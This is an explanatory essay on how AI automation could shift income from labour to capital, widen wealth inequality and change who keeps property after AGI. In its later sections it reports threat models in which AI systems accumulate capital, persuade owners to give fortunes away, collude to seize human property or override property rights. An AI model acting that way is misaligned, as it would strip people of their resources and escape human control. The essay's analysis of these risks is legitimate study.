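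Even strong demand for human services might leave workers with a small share of income, because owners don't have to spend their income on consumption. Suppose machines produce everything except human services, and people invest half of all income in more machines. If 40 per cent of the remaining income is spent on human services, and 60 per cent of that reaches workers as wages, workers will receive 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 12 per cent, of all income. If nobody invested, they would receive 24 per cent. The very rich tend to save a lot, so the lower figure may be closer to the actual share.

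On the other hand, a huge number of robots would not necessarily bring their owners a huge share of income. Patel points out that the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. People have so far run out of valuable uses for computation about as fast as it has become cheaper. Trammell accepts that something similar could happen under full automation, so in theory capital's share of income could rise or fall.

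Demand for computing may now be keeping up. Patel says an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, costs more to rent than three years ago, even though better chips have come out since. Smarter models have made each hour of computing more valuable. If AI keeps creating uses for machines faster than people tire of them, Trammell's prediction looks more likely than Imas's. A labour share that is small but well above zero seems plausible for a long time, though it would depend on a preference for human service that researchers have barely measured.

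### What do the latest figures show?

American workers' share of income is at a record low. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). 2026 is on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The share was 58 per cent in 1980 and 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

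The official annual version of this series is "Compensation of employees, paid" in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a separate measure of labour's share, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the work of self-employed people. This measure was 63.9 per cent at the start of 2000 (Popular Information, 2026) and 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026).

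| United States | Earlier | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | 58% (1980) | 49.6% |
| Labour share of output in businesses outside farming | 63.9% (early 2000) | 52.7% |

These numbers fit the prediction that nearly all income will go to capital, but most of the fall in labour's share came before AI could have caused it. Barr, a Federal Reserve official, said in a speech that the share had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began falling in 2001 (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). GDN Online mentions weaker unions and globalisation as causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains behind the recent divergence largely predate the AI boom.

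The rest doesn't all go to capitalists, either. Gross domestic income includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. The think tank ITIF finds that rental income rose by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose by 68 per cent. It blames a housing shortage, much as Rognlie did. Gross income also includes the money needed to replace worn-out capital. As companies buy more AI chips that lose 30 per cent of their value each year, the gross capital share could rise even if owners had no more left to spend.

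The measured fall in labour's share of income also depends on accounting rules. In the discussion with Patel, Imas mentions research suggesting that the American labour share has not fallen at all if statisticians apply the same rules throughout. The estimate for self-employed people probably also exaggerates the fall, according to a study that Rognlie cites.

Even a perfect measure of the labour share could not settle the question within a few years, because Trammell and Patel predict a change that would begin only when machines could work without people. Until then, better AI might raise the labour share by making the remaining human work more valuable. The share could therefore rise over the next decade and still collapse later. If it fell instead, the causes could be the same as those of the fall since 2001.

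Capital's share of the value created along individual products' supply chains might give an earlier warning. Trammell says that capital receives about half of the value of American computers and electronics, counting everyone who helped make the parts and the machines, and that this share has been very stable. It would be 100 per cent for a fully automated product.

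## Would the richest owners keep pulling away from everyone else?

If owners of capital collected nearly all income, incomes would be at least as unequal as wealth is now. That alone would not make inequality keep growing. Suppose everybody owned shares in a single fund that held all the world's capital. Some people would own a million times as much as others, but if they all saved the same fraction of their income, every holding would grow at the same rate and the ratios would never change. The richest would keep pulling away only if they saved a larger fraction of their income, earned higher returns or took better risks than other people, and if their heirs didn't spend the money.

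### How unequal ownership is now

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth contained the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income figure to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

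Trammell and Patel expect the figure to rise further because the rich and the poor own different things. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, but a cheap house in Kansas City can't be used to build robots, and little of its value comes from land. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A house would still save its owner from paying rent, which might matter more to her than its price.

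Company shares are more likely to gain from automation. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent owned 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the bottom half owned 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient for shares is at least 0.9.

The top 1 per cent of U.S. households hold 32.5 per cent of household wealth, the largest share since records began in 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3 per cent, according to the latest Federal Reserve figures (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The top 1 per cent also own 88 times as much stock as the bottom half (Duprey, 2026, *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock*).

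The very richest have gained the most. *The Gap Between the Rich and the Very, Very Rich* (Ensign and Lahart, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1 per cent more than doubled between the end of 2019 and June 2026, to about $28 trillion. The rest of the top 1 per cent gained 68 per cent, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). About $10 trillion of the top 0.1 per cent's $14.5 trillion gain came from shares and mutual funds, which fits Trammell and Patel's expectations.

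However, the bottom half's wealth grew by a larger percentage than any other group's, because of rising house prices and pandemic relief. The richest were pulling away from the merely rich, while the poorest half, which started with very little, slightly reduced the ratio of the richest group's wealth to its own.

Some of the long-run rise in wealth concentration also has a harmless explanation, which is that people with a secure state pension need less wealth of their own. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, describes a study which found that Social Security and Medicare had reduced saving among the bottom 90 per cent. Changes in taxes and benefits explained nearly half the rise in wealth concentration over the past half-century.

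### How a difference in saving compounds

Suppose two families start with the same capital, earn 10 per cent a year on it and have no wages. One saves 90 per cent of its income, so its capital grows by 9 per cent a year. The other saves 60 per cent, so its capital grows by 6 per cent. After 50 years the first family has 74 times its original capital and the second has 18 times. The first is then about four times as rich as the second, and after a century it is 16 times as rich.

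The gap opens much faster when returns are high:

| Yearly return | Years until the thriftier family is four times as rich |
|---|---|
| 3% | 157 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 30% | 19 |
| 100% | 8 |

If Albrecht is right that accumulation eventually pushes returns after depreciation down to the 3 to 5 per cent that savers need, the divergence would take several generations. If robot factories could copy themselves every year, it would take less than a decade.

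The same example shows why wealth can be a misleading measure of living standards. At the start, the second family spends 40 per cent of its income and the first only 10 per cent, so the thriftier family lives on less for almost the whole 50 years. thezvi reports a similar objection from Tom Holden, that people should care about unequal consumption, not unequal wealth. That seems right for food and holidays, but a family can use a fortune to control companies without spending it.

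Trammell and Patel argue that if nearly all income came from capital, anyone who persistently saved more than others would eventually be among the rich. Rich people already save more than poor people, but the argument doesn't depend on this. In the discussion Patel hosted, Imas objected that people usually accumulate wealth to win admiration, and then spend it. But a few people who kept saving would be enough to widen the gap, because their wealth would outgrow everyone else's, and Imas said he had no reply to this.

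### Do bigger fortunes earn higher returns?

Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, and argued that they could afford better managers and a wider range of investments. Cheap AI advice might remove part of this advantage. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget for advice will eventually get equally good advice, but budgets will still differ. If the best advice cost $1 million a year regardless of the amount invested, it would take 0.1 per cent of a billionaire's wealth each year, but all of a 10 per cent return on $10 million. Small investors could pool their money to share the cost, as they already do in index funds.

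Pooling doesn't help if the best investments are closed to the public. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this to more of a company's value now lying in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and the company doesn't want to reveal. Only large investors can investigate such a company before buying. Trammell and Patel add that companies would have even less reason to go public in a very unequal world, because ordinary savers would have so little to invest.

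Trammell was less worried by June 2026. In the discussion with Patel, he said that well under 20 per cent of the market value of all but the smallest American companies was in private companies, that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon, and that AI could reduce the burden of disclosure. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, began trading that month, according to Stateline's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy its shares, but the early owners had already made an enormous gain before the public could buy, and the listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire.

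Many of today's largest fortunes belong to founders rather than to the heirs of earlier investors. Trammell and Patel argue that this turnover among the richest would end once AI systems founded new companies, because the profits would go to whoever owned the AI.

### Risk and the Kelly rule

Attitudes to risk would also affect who ended up richest. An investor who follows the Kelly rule stakes the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. Suppose a venture either doubles or halves the money in it each year, with equal probability, while cash earns nothing.

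| Part of wealth in the venture | Average growth a year | Typical growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Half (the Kelly rule) | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| All | 25% | 0% |

"Typical" means growth over a period with as many good years as bad ones. An investor who puts all her money into an asset that doubles in good years and halves in bad ones ends such a period where she began. If she keeps half in cash and rebalances every year, her wealth rises by half in a good year and falls by a quarter in a bad one. After 25 of each, she has 19 times what she started with. Investing everything gives a higher average across investors only because a few of them get extraordinarily lucky.

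Trammell and Patel point out that if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who invested roughly by this rule would eventually own almost everything, while both cautious and reckless investors would fall behind. They advise people who are not already rich to take unusually large risks if they want to catch up, but warn that most of them will go bust. The mathematical result doesn't specify how long this would take, and over a few decades luck could matter more than following the rule.

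### Heirs, trusts and foundations

In the discussion with Patel, Trammell says that some people have always wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, but their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel adds that the Rockefellers had no index funds, so a family that didn't own the few companies creating most of the economy's growth fell behind.

Full automation could weaken these limits. An heir who wastes a fortune today can get a job, but a family without capital or wages might never recover. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital, perhaps with AI systems that reliably follow the founder's instructions. If medicine greatly extended life, some owners might never hand over their fortunes.

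Dividing a fortune among children would slow its growth, but possibly not by enough to stop the richest families from pulling further ahead. In the earlier example, the thriftier family's lead grows 2.3-fold in 30 years. Even if that family had twice as many children as the other, each child's lead would be slightly larger than the parents' lead was.

Philanthropy can concentrate wealth as well as disperse it. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year. If they earned 30 per cent, they could spend that much and still grow by about a quarter every year. The money might do a great deal of good, but a small group of trustees would control more and more of it.

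### Countries that start with little capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They could grow by importing existing machines and methods because they had many workers who could produce much more with better equipment. Trammell and Patel argue that poor countries could no longer catch up this way if machines didn't need workers. Countries' relative incomes would then roughly reflect how much capital each had per person at the start.

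Natural resources would help some countries, but foreigners own much of the developing world's resources, including about half of South Africa's. Poor countries could instead buy shares in the companies that gain from AI. In the discussion with Patel, Trammell suggests doing this through sovereign (state-owned) wealth funds or by subsidising citizens' purchases. High returns would make even small savings valuable, though a country with very little to invest would still fall far behind in relative terms.

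Imas thinks much depends on whether AI is more like electricity or social media. Most of the gains from electricity went to its users, while social media platforms kept much of the value they created. If free AI models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, businesses in Nigeria could benefit without owning an AI company. That would raise Nigerian living standards, but it would not by itself restore the advantage poor countries used to get from their workers.

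### Would money buy talent?

The blogger L Rudolf L argued in December 2024 that AI capable of replacing human labour could fix the social order in place. At present, rich people struggle to hire exceptional talent, because they often can't tell who is talented and the most talented people may care more about their own projects than about a salary. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX became far more successful.

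AI would remove these difficulties. Once an AI had proved itself as a researcher, anyone with enough computer chips could run copies of it. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies without finding any human founders. People without money would lose their best way of competing with people who had it. L Rudolf L thinks politics might be an exception, because voters may still want human politicians.

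This is a strong argument that poor people would find it harder to become rich, but a weaker one that today's rich would keep their places. If every wealthy investor could copy the same researcher, none of them would gain an advantage from it. Profits would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as energy or suitable land, who might not be the richest people today.

### Scott Alexander's reply

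In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a response to L Rudolf L, Scott Alexander starts by assuming that everyone will have about equally good AI advice and so earn the same return, which would freeze inequality rather than increase it. He then gives eight reasons why even this freeze might not happen.

The question would be irrelevant if AI killed everyone or abolished property altogether. Alexander doubts that a benevolent AI would equalize wealth, because companies and governments would rather have AI systems that obey them.

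He puts more weight on taxation. In the example of the two families, a tax that took more than a third of the thriftier family's income would stop it from pulling away, whatever the rate of return, as long as neither family changed the fraction it saved. That rate is not extreme, but the tax would be hard to collect from people who could move their capital elsewhere.

Alexander also suggests that rich people might have thousands of children using artificial wombs and robot nannies. He concedes that this wouldn't solve the problem, since some would choose not to divide their fortunes.

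Space might offer another way out. The rich could move to a world of their own and leave everyone else on Earth. Their descendants might eventually outnumber the people left behind and be fairly equal among themselves. Or the rich could rule separate planets and compete for settlers by offering them better lives. That competition would protect people only if they could afford to leave a bad ruler, and a ruler with robots might not need settlers.

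Alexander imagines a universal basic income of $50,000 and investments that grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of her payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent everything has only the next $50,000. He concludes that the most important inequality might be between generations, because people born before the change would have had centuries longer to invest. But the saver and her friend had access to the same return, so the example contradicts his assumption that equal returns would freeze inequality. The saver also doesn't gain on a billionaire, whose $1 billion has become $1 trillion and who is still 40,000 times as rich as she is.

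Alexander's remaining reasons are that there might be little left worth buying, and that people might live in virtual worlds where anyone could be the richest person around. Both are good reasons not to worry about envy, but they are less reassuring about power, because somebody would still own the computers running the virtual worlds.

In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, published on Astral Codex Ten in January 2026, Alexander calls rule by a few oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and limitless abundance. He thinks most people would do well even under such rule, because some of the oligarchs would be generous. He notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth.

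L Rudolf L calculates that if American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to people abroad, their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before the gifts could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. If they gave 10 per cent, it would have to grow about 7,000-fold. That would take more than 90 years at a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, but only a few years if wealth doubled every few months. Gifts could therefore end poverty quickly if the economy grew that fast, but people would depend on owners who could stop giving.

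### Does the gap matter if everyone is rich?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they could satisfy everyone's material desires. He argues that Trammell and Patel's worry comes from people's habit of judging their lives against other people's. Social media has made this habit worse by showing people private jets and beautiful beaches, even though their phones would have amazed the richest person of 50 years ago. If envy survives automation, Thompson adds, so will the desire for human company and human-made things, which would give people paid work.

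Thompson is right that a family can be much better off while falling behind. In the savings example, the family that saves less still becomes 18 times as rich in 50 years. But if happiness depends mainly on comparison with others, as he says, that growth might not make the family much happier, and the widening gap would be a real harm.

The evidence suggests that people may mind inequality less than Thompson's explanation implies. Conversable Economist's *economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis by Nicolas Sommet and colleagues, who found no overall effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health. But they rated 80 per cent of the studies at high risk of bias and found a link between inequality and worse mental health in low-income samples, according to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Meta-analytical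 effect of economic inequality on well-being or mental health*.

These studies also compare societies in which most adults can earn a living. None covers a country with an income Gini of 0.95, where most people live on transfers from a few owners. The results are decent evidence that a neighbour's larger house does little harm, but they provide little evidence about the effects of that kind of dependence.

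According to thezvi, Patel thinks it would be hard to justify letting Larry Page's heirs own galaxies even if everyone else had $10 million a year. thezvi would happily accept that arrangement if the political system were stable. His main worry is that great wealth turns into power, and he quotes the investor Paul Graham's concern that rich people will tilt elections, buy pardons or take over the news media. Abundance would not prevent that, and people who no longer had to work for a living could no longer strike.

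## Could today's owners keep what they own?

The forecast that the richest will keep getting richer relative to everyone else assumes that they will still own their capital. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. One is that people will remain the main holders of capital. Another is that they will be able to make sensible decisions about it when machines far outthink them. A third is that somebody will enforce their claims indefinitely and without limit, up to the ownership of galaxies. He sees little reason to expect these assumptions to hold.

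Trammell and Patel's advice on how to inherit a share of the future is worth following only if the inheritance lasts. They could reply that they only set out to explore what follows if Piketty's model of inequality comes true, but giving readers advice goes further than that.

Whether it lasts depends on how many powerful AI systems there are and on whether they are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue the goals their designers or users intended. People who disagree about property often have different assumptions about both:

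| Claim | AI systems' aims | Number of powerful AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Owners lose ground slowly in a lawful market | Law-abiding, but able to keep some of what they earn | Many |
| AI systems seize what people own | Misaligned | One, or several that can act together |
| Designers decide whether property survives | Aligned with the designers | One, or a few with similar designs |
| Savers lose their holdings in the transition | Any | Any, including rivals at war |
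| Law protects owners | Possibly misaligned | Many, with none stronger than the rest combined |

### Slow loss in a lawful market

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge expects humans to lose their dominance even if AI develops slowly, everyone obeys the law, and humans start out owning all the capital. He compares them to landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution with most of the capital and control of the political system but were a minor force at best within 100 to 200 years.

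One reason is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Land gave fairly predictable returns. Factories and railways were riskier, but they earned more and their owners could keep expanding them. After AGI, the valuable kind might be computing power, the AI systems themselves or something nobody has thought of yet.

Landowners also didn't know what the new businesses were worth. Suppose a landlord has two sites. One industrialist could make £100 a year on the first before paying rent, and another £60 on the second. If the landlord knew this, they would charge £100 and £60 and keep everything. But a landlord who can't tell the industrialists apart has to charge both the same rent, and does best by asking £60, which brings in £120 and leaves the first industrialist with £40 to invest. Millidge expects AI systems to build up their own capital in this way, because people won't be able to tell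 how much each system could earn with the money they lend it.

He thinks owners can't hold on to a fast-growing economy unless they capture all the new value, because any leak compounds. How much they lose depends on the size of the leak. As a simple model, suppose all capital earns the same return, everyone reinvests everything, and AI systems keep a fraction ℓ of the return on human-owned capital. Once the economy has grown G-fold, people's wealth has grown G^(1 − ℓ)-fold, so their share of the total has fallen to G^(−ℓ) times its starting value.

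| Part of returns that leaks | People's share after thousandfold growth | Growth in people's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93% | 933-fold |
| 10% | 50% | 501-fold |
| 50% | 3% | 32-fold |

With a 1 per cent leak, the economy would have to grow by a factor of about 10³⁰ before people lost half of their share. Millidge is right that the share eventually approaches zero, but that could take longer than anyone needs to plan for. He thinks the real leak is much larger, because established owners probably capture less than half of new value today. Even with a leak that large, people would be 32 times richer, and he accepts that they might live far better than they do now.

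Today's leak of profits from investors to entrepreneurs may be a poor guide to the future, however, since it exists largely because nobody owns entrepreneurs. If investors owned the AI entrepreneurs, as Trammell and Patel expect, the investors would keep the profits. The slow loss would therefore require AI systems that can keep money for themselves. Millidge sees little direct commercial reason to build such systems, but thinks they could arise by mistake, through malice, or because companies find it profitable to grant AI a little more autonomy each year. He would prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and earn enough to cover their own costs, while still allowing AI tools.

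### Would an index fund solve the problem?

Millidge argues that no investor can buy a share of everything, because most growth comes from new firms, many of which need only a little outside money at the start and then expand out of their own profits. This is Millidge's reply to the obvious objection that the aristocrats should have diversified so that they didn't need to guess which kind of capital would matter.

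The growth of private companies gives a rough measure of how quickly existing owners' share of capital might shrink. Investors who held every public company and nothing else owned 92 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2025. Their share shrank by about half a per cent a year, a pace at which it would halve in about 136 years. The true loss could be smaller, since public companies own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. It could also be larger, because index funds buy newly listed companies only after the founders have made their early gains.

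Owners who know little about their investments won't necessarily lose their wealth. Index investors have done well because better-informed traders compete to set the prices. But in the model, owners' losses depend on how much the economy grows rather than on how many years pass. If AI produced a century's worth of growth in a few years, owners could lose as much in those years as they would otherwise have lost in a century.

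Large university endowments are better evidence that owners can move old wealth into new kinds of capital. The largest earned their high returns between 1980 and 2010, while personal computers and the internet were arriving. But 30 years is short, and the trustees could question and dismiss their managers.

Owners might find it much harder to keep control of their companies if AIs manage them. Millidge points out that shareholders already have little control, because managers know more about any one firm and have more reason to care about it. If AI managers were also faster and cleverer than shareholders, people could still legally own companies long after they had stopped making any decisions about them.

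Owners might even give their property away. Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026) compares people dealing with far more capable AI to five-year-olds dealing with their parents. Parents can often change what a child wants just by pointing out the consequences. An owner with an AI adviser that persuasive might willingly sign over a fortune, and diversifying her investments would not protect her.

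### Who would stop AI systems from taking it?

Ownership often amounts to a row in a database that a state or company runs, as Kulveit notes. That record protects the owner only while the state can monitor what happens to the property, has the force to intervene and is willing to use it. Economists usually take these conditions as given, which is reasonable when they are studying ordinary markets.

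Kulveit also thinks capital and labour may become less distinct. AI systems might multiply as machines do and make decisions as workers do. People might own these systems, or the systems might own themselves and hold capital too. An AI that spent its own money on its own goals would be a consumer, so the economy could keep running without human customers.

Kulveit cites *Capital in the 22nd Century* as an example of economics that overlooks such possibilities. He calculates that if a forecast depends on ten assumptions, each 60 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6 per cent. That would be correct if the assumptions were independent, but they are not. If AI systems respect the law, for example, people are also more likely to keep control of their investments.

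thezvi sees a dilemma over whether AI systems may own property. Without that right, they would find it hard to trade. With it, the AI systems that somebody had told to maximise returns would end up with the capital, even if everyone respected human claims. And if people didn't lose their wealth quickly enough, he would expect AI systems to band together and take it while respecting one another's property. He says this has commonly happened to groups that had lost their power but still held a lot of wealth.

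One commenter on Millidge's essay argues that a very powerful AI that disliked the results of capitalism would remove the system, or rebuild it without human property rights, rather than win slowly inside it. This objection is strong if a single misaligned AI is dominant. It is weaker if there are many AIs, because each has to consider what the others would do.

### Could the law protect people from AI?

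In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares people in a world of vastly superior robots to retirees choosing a country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who respect their savings, whether or not those neighbours share their values. Hanson thinks people could prosper for a long time if the law that kept the peace among the robots also governed how the robots dealt with people.

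Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* explains why robots might keep to such a law even if they didn't care about people. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. To break it, those with most of the power would have to change sides at the same moment. Anyone organising this could be punished if a single recruit informed on them. A successful robbery would also set a precedent for robbing minorities, and many of the robbers could be in the next one.

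Grace thinks a large population of powerful AI systems could be safe even for powerless people. Neither of her reasons depends on kindness, but she admits that she can't tell how much of today's stability comes from empathy, which AI systems might lack. Her argument fails if one AI is stronger than everyone else combined, since it would need no allies.

Guive Assadi makes the fullest case for this view in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). Alaska has roughly $1 trillion of wealth, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it, and would easily win a war over it. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. He argues that AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

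The risk needed to deter AI systems from taking people's shares depends on how much people own. Suppose people own a fraction h of all shares, and the AI systems cancel those shares. Every AI system's stake then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − h). Suppose the theft also creates a probability p that any given AI system later loses everything in the same way. On average, it gains if (1 − p)/(1 − h) is greater than 1, which means that p is less than h. If people own 1 per cent of the economy, a risk of just over 1 per cent is therefore enough to deter the AI systems, but if people own 90 per cent, the risk has to be above 90 per cent.

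This leaves out punishment and damage to the economy, both of which would make theft less attractive. Still, it suggests that fear of setting a precedent protects people much better when they own little of the economy than when they own nearly all of it, as they do at the start of Trammell and Patel's forecast.

Assadi thinks the economic damage would be severe. His example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized farm produce and abolished private trade. The economy collapsed and Lenin retreated within a few years, but he did not return the large factories to their former owners. An economy may need stable property rules without needing today's owners to keep their property.

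*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar objection. People who see a farmer take a hen's eggs don't conclude that he will steal from his neighbours, and AI systems could likewise rob people without alarming one another. They might be able to make deals among themselves by inspecting each other's minds for honesty, or by jointly building a third AI that both sides trusted. People couldn't join such a deal, because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

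Assadi replies that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. He adds that large differences in sophistication don't usually lead to theft. Amazon, for example, is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet the man is safe. He is, but partly because the police and courts are stronger than either of them and Amazon doesn't control them. *Superintelligence and Law* anticipates that AI agents will use contracts and courts, but also that they may come to write, interpret and enforce the law. If they do, they would in effect control the institutions that protect weaker owners from them.

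Law has sometimes protected weaker owners when power changed hands. The British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses from before colonial rule kept their lands until 1948. Assadi notes that even the Mongols did not take everything from the people they conquered. But Andrew Jackson's administration removed the Cherokees from their land even though they had treaties with the United States and had adopted modern farming. Assadi argues that this was a damaging mistake for the United States, because other tribes then had less reason to trust its offers, but the damage came too late to help the Cherokees.

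His worst case is Tasmania, where a technologically advanced society suddenly met a small, isolated one. He concludes that people would be safer if AI systems entered the economy gradually and mixed with human organisations. Grace agrees that a sharp division between people and AI would be dangerous, because conspirators could easily use it to split the world into two sides. She would want the same laws for people and AI, and a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures.

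Assadi thinks a gradual change is likely. In January 2026 he put the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without needing more chips, at 5 to 10 per cent, though he admits that the data behind such estimates are extremely noisy. Anyone who thinks an explosion is likely should have much less confidence in the law, since one system might get far ahead before the others could resist.

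Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib also want AI systems to have rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety* uses game theory to argue that under current law, people and AI systems would each do best by permanently disabling the other. Rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for damages would let both sides gain more from repeated small trades. But Assadi points out that the proposal assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. The proposal would do less for people who live off their investments and have nothing else to sell.

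An AI that can own property has something to lose in a revolt, but it can also keep the profits that Millidge expects human owners to lose. People might therefore have to accept slowly losing their share to reduce the risk of losing everything at once.

### Property as a design choice

Suppose instead that the first superintelligence is aligned and becomes powerful enough to ignore everyone else. It would honour property only as far as its designers had made it do so. Several designs would count as aligned, and they would treat a billionaire very differently:

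| What the AI does | What happens to existing fortunes |
|---|---|
| Obeys the law | They last until the law changes |
| Follows the instructions of a small group | They last while the group allows it |
| Promotes everyone's welfare | They last only where that helps people in general |
| Protects the property people held on a certain date | They last as long as the AI does |

Hanson's argument favours the design that obeys the law. One commenter on his post observed that designers who could make robots value obeying the law could also give them other values, such as non-violence. The designers would then have to decide whether obeying the law was enough, or a government might decide for them. Shareholders could perhaps influence the decision while the AI company still needed their money, but a finished superintelligence wouldn't need it.

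If a small group kept control of the AI, thezvi expects it would share some of the wealth but not the control. If there were several superintelligences of different designs, no single group could decide whether today's owners keep their property. The AI systems would have to bargain with each other, and the outcome for owners would again depend on whether the bargain included them.

### Is it worth saving for life after AGI?

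Trammell and Ho (2026) warn in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people who have little savings when AGI arrives and then lose their jobs could be unable to support themselves. Trammell and Patel suggest starting to save early and choosing capital that its owners can move if a tax or another shock hits the country where it is.

L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* prompted much of this dispute, partly because many readers took "capital" to mean money. According to a later note, the main concern was instead that once machines replace workers, society will have less reason to care about people, and those who are already powerful will be harder to dislodge. Someone could accept this and still doubt that personal savings would help.

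Today's savings might not survive the transition to superintelligence, or might matter little after it. A war over AI could destroy the assets or kill their owner. Whoever controls the AI systems might redistribute wealth equally, or give it to their friends. In either case, what a person had saved beforehand would make little difference. And if all goes well, everyone might be so rich that having more money would probably not make them much happier.

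Saving therefore helps mainly in the cases between disaster and general abundance, where property survives but governments and charities don't provide for people without it. Those cases may be unlikely, but having no savings in them would be terrible, so it seems sensible to insure against them. The savings might not need to be large. Someone who needs $20,000 a year could live on the returns from about $67,000 if it earned 30 per cent after inflation, but would need $400,000 if it earned 5 per cent.

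The argument is weaker for people who want to save to influence the future. World wealth is roughly $500 trillion, so $1 million is two billionths of it. If people spend $10 billion in total on making AI development go well, the same $1 million would be one ten-thousandth of that, a share 50,000 times as large. A share of the spending isn't the same as a share of the influence, and most of the $500 trillion belongs to people who will never spend it on the distant future, so the comparison overstates the competition a patient donor would face. But she would also need to still own her money when she wanted to spend it.

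## Would ownership or control pass to the state?

Governments run most of the courts, police and armies that protect owners today, so a government could take the machines if it wanted them. It could also gain much of the control at less expense by leaving the machines with their owners and giving the owners orders. In 2026 American politicians and AI companies made competing proposals for giving the public a share of the industry. The proposals differ over who would control the shares more than their supporters usually admit.

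### Why a government might want more

The most immediate reason is security, since few governments would leave a technology that could decide a war entirely to its owners. The United States already has ways to intervene. *AI Brought to You by the Feds*, from the American Action Forum, reports that the Trump administration has taken shares in more than a dozen companies, partly under the Defense Production Act, a law meant to secure supplies for national defence, and partly by converting government loans into shares. Its single "golden share" in US Steel gives it a good deal of control with almost no ownership, because the share carries no claim on profits but lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters.

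The economic case for private ownership would also weaken if machines did the work and founded the companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects something like this and thinks the main difficulty would then be spreading the gains widely rather than encouraging growth, according to WBOC's *Anthropic AI Disruptions*. Trammell and Patel add Piketty's point that people think income from inherited capital is less deserved than wages. A government might therefore equalise that income without making people fear for their other rights.

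But somebody would still have to save, because when growth comes from building more machines, a tax that reduces saving lowers the growth rate. Suppose machines earn 30 per cent a year and their owners reinvest 80 per cent of that, so the stock grows by 24 per cent a year. If the government taxes away half of the income and gives it to people who spend it all, growth falls to 12 per cent. After ten years there would be about three times as many machines as at the start, instead of nearly nine times. A state that owned the machines could avoid this by reinvesting the income itself, though voters might prefer to have the income paid out to them.

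Trammell and Ho suggest that managing wealth could become a natural monopoly, a service that a single organisation can supply most cheaply, if large funds keep earning higher returns than small ones. This is a reason to expect one enormous fund, but a private company could run it. Expecting a state fund also requires assuming that people would trust a government with that much power more than they would trust a fund manager.

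### How high returns speed up capital flight

A government that taxes capital heavily may lose it, because people care much less about where their machines are than about where they themselves live. Owners build their next machines in another country and leave most of the existing ones where they are.

Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. Say she has $100 of machines in each when one country raises its tax. From then on, she invests all her earnings from both countries in the one that didn't raise its tax. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the machines never wear out and ignore the tax she pays in the meantime.

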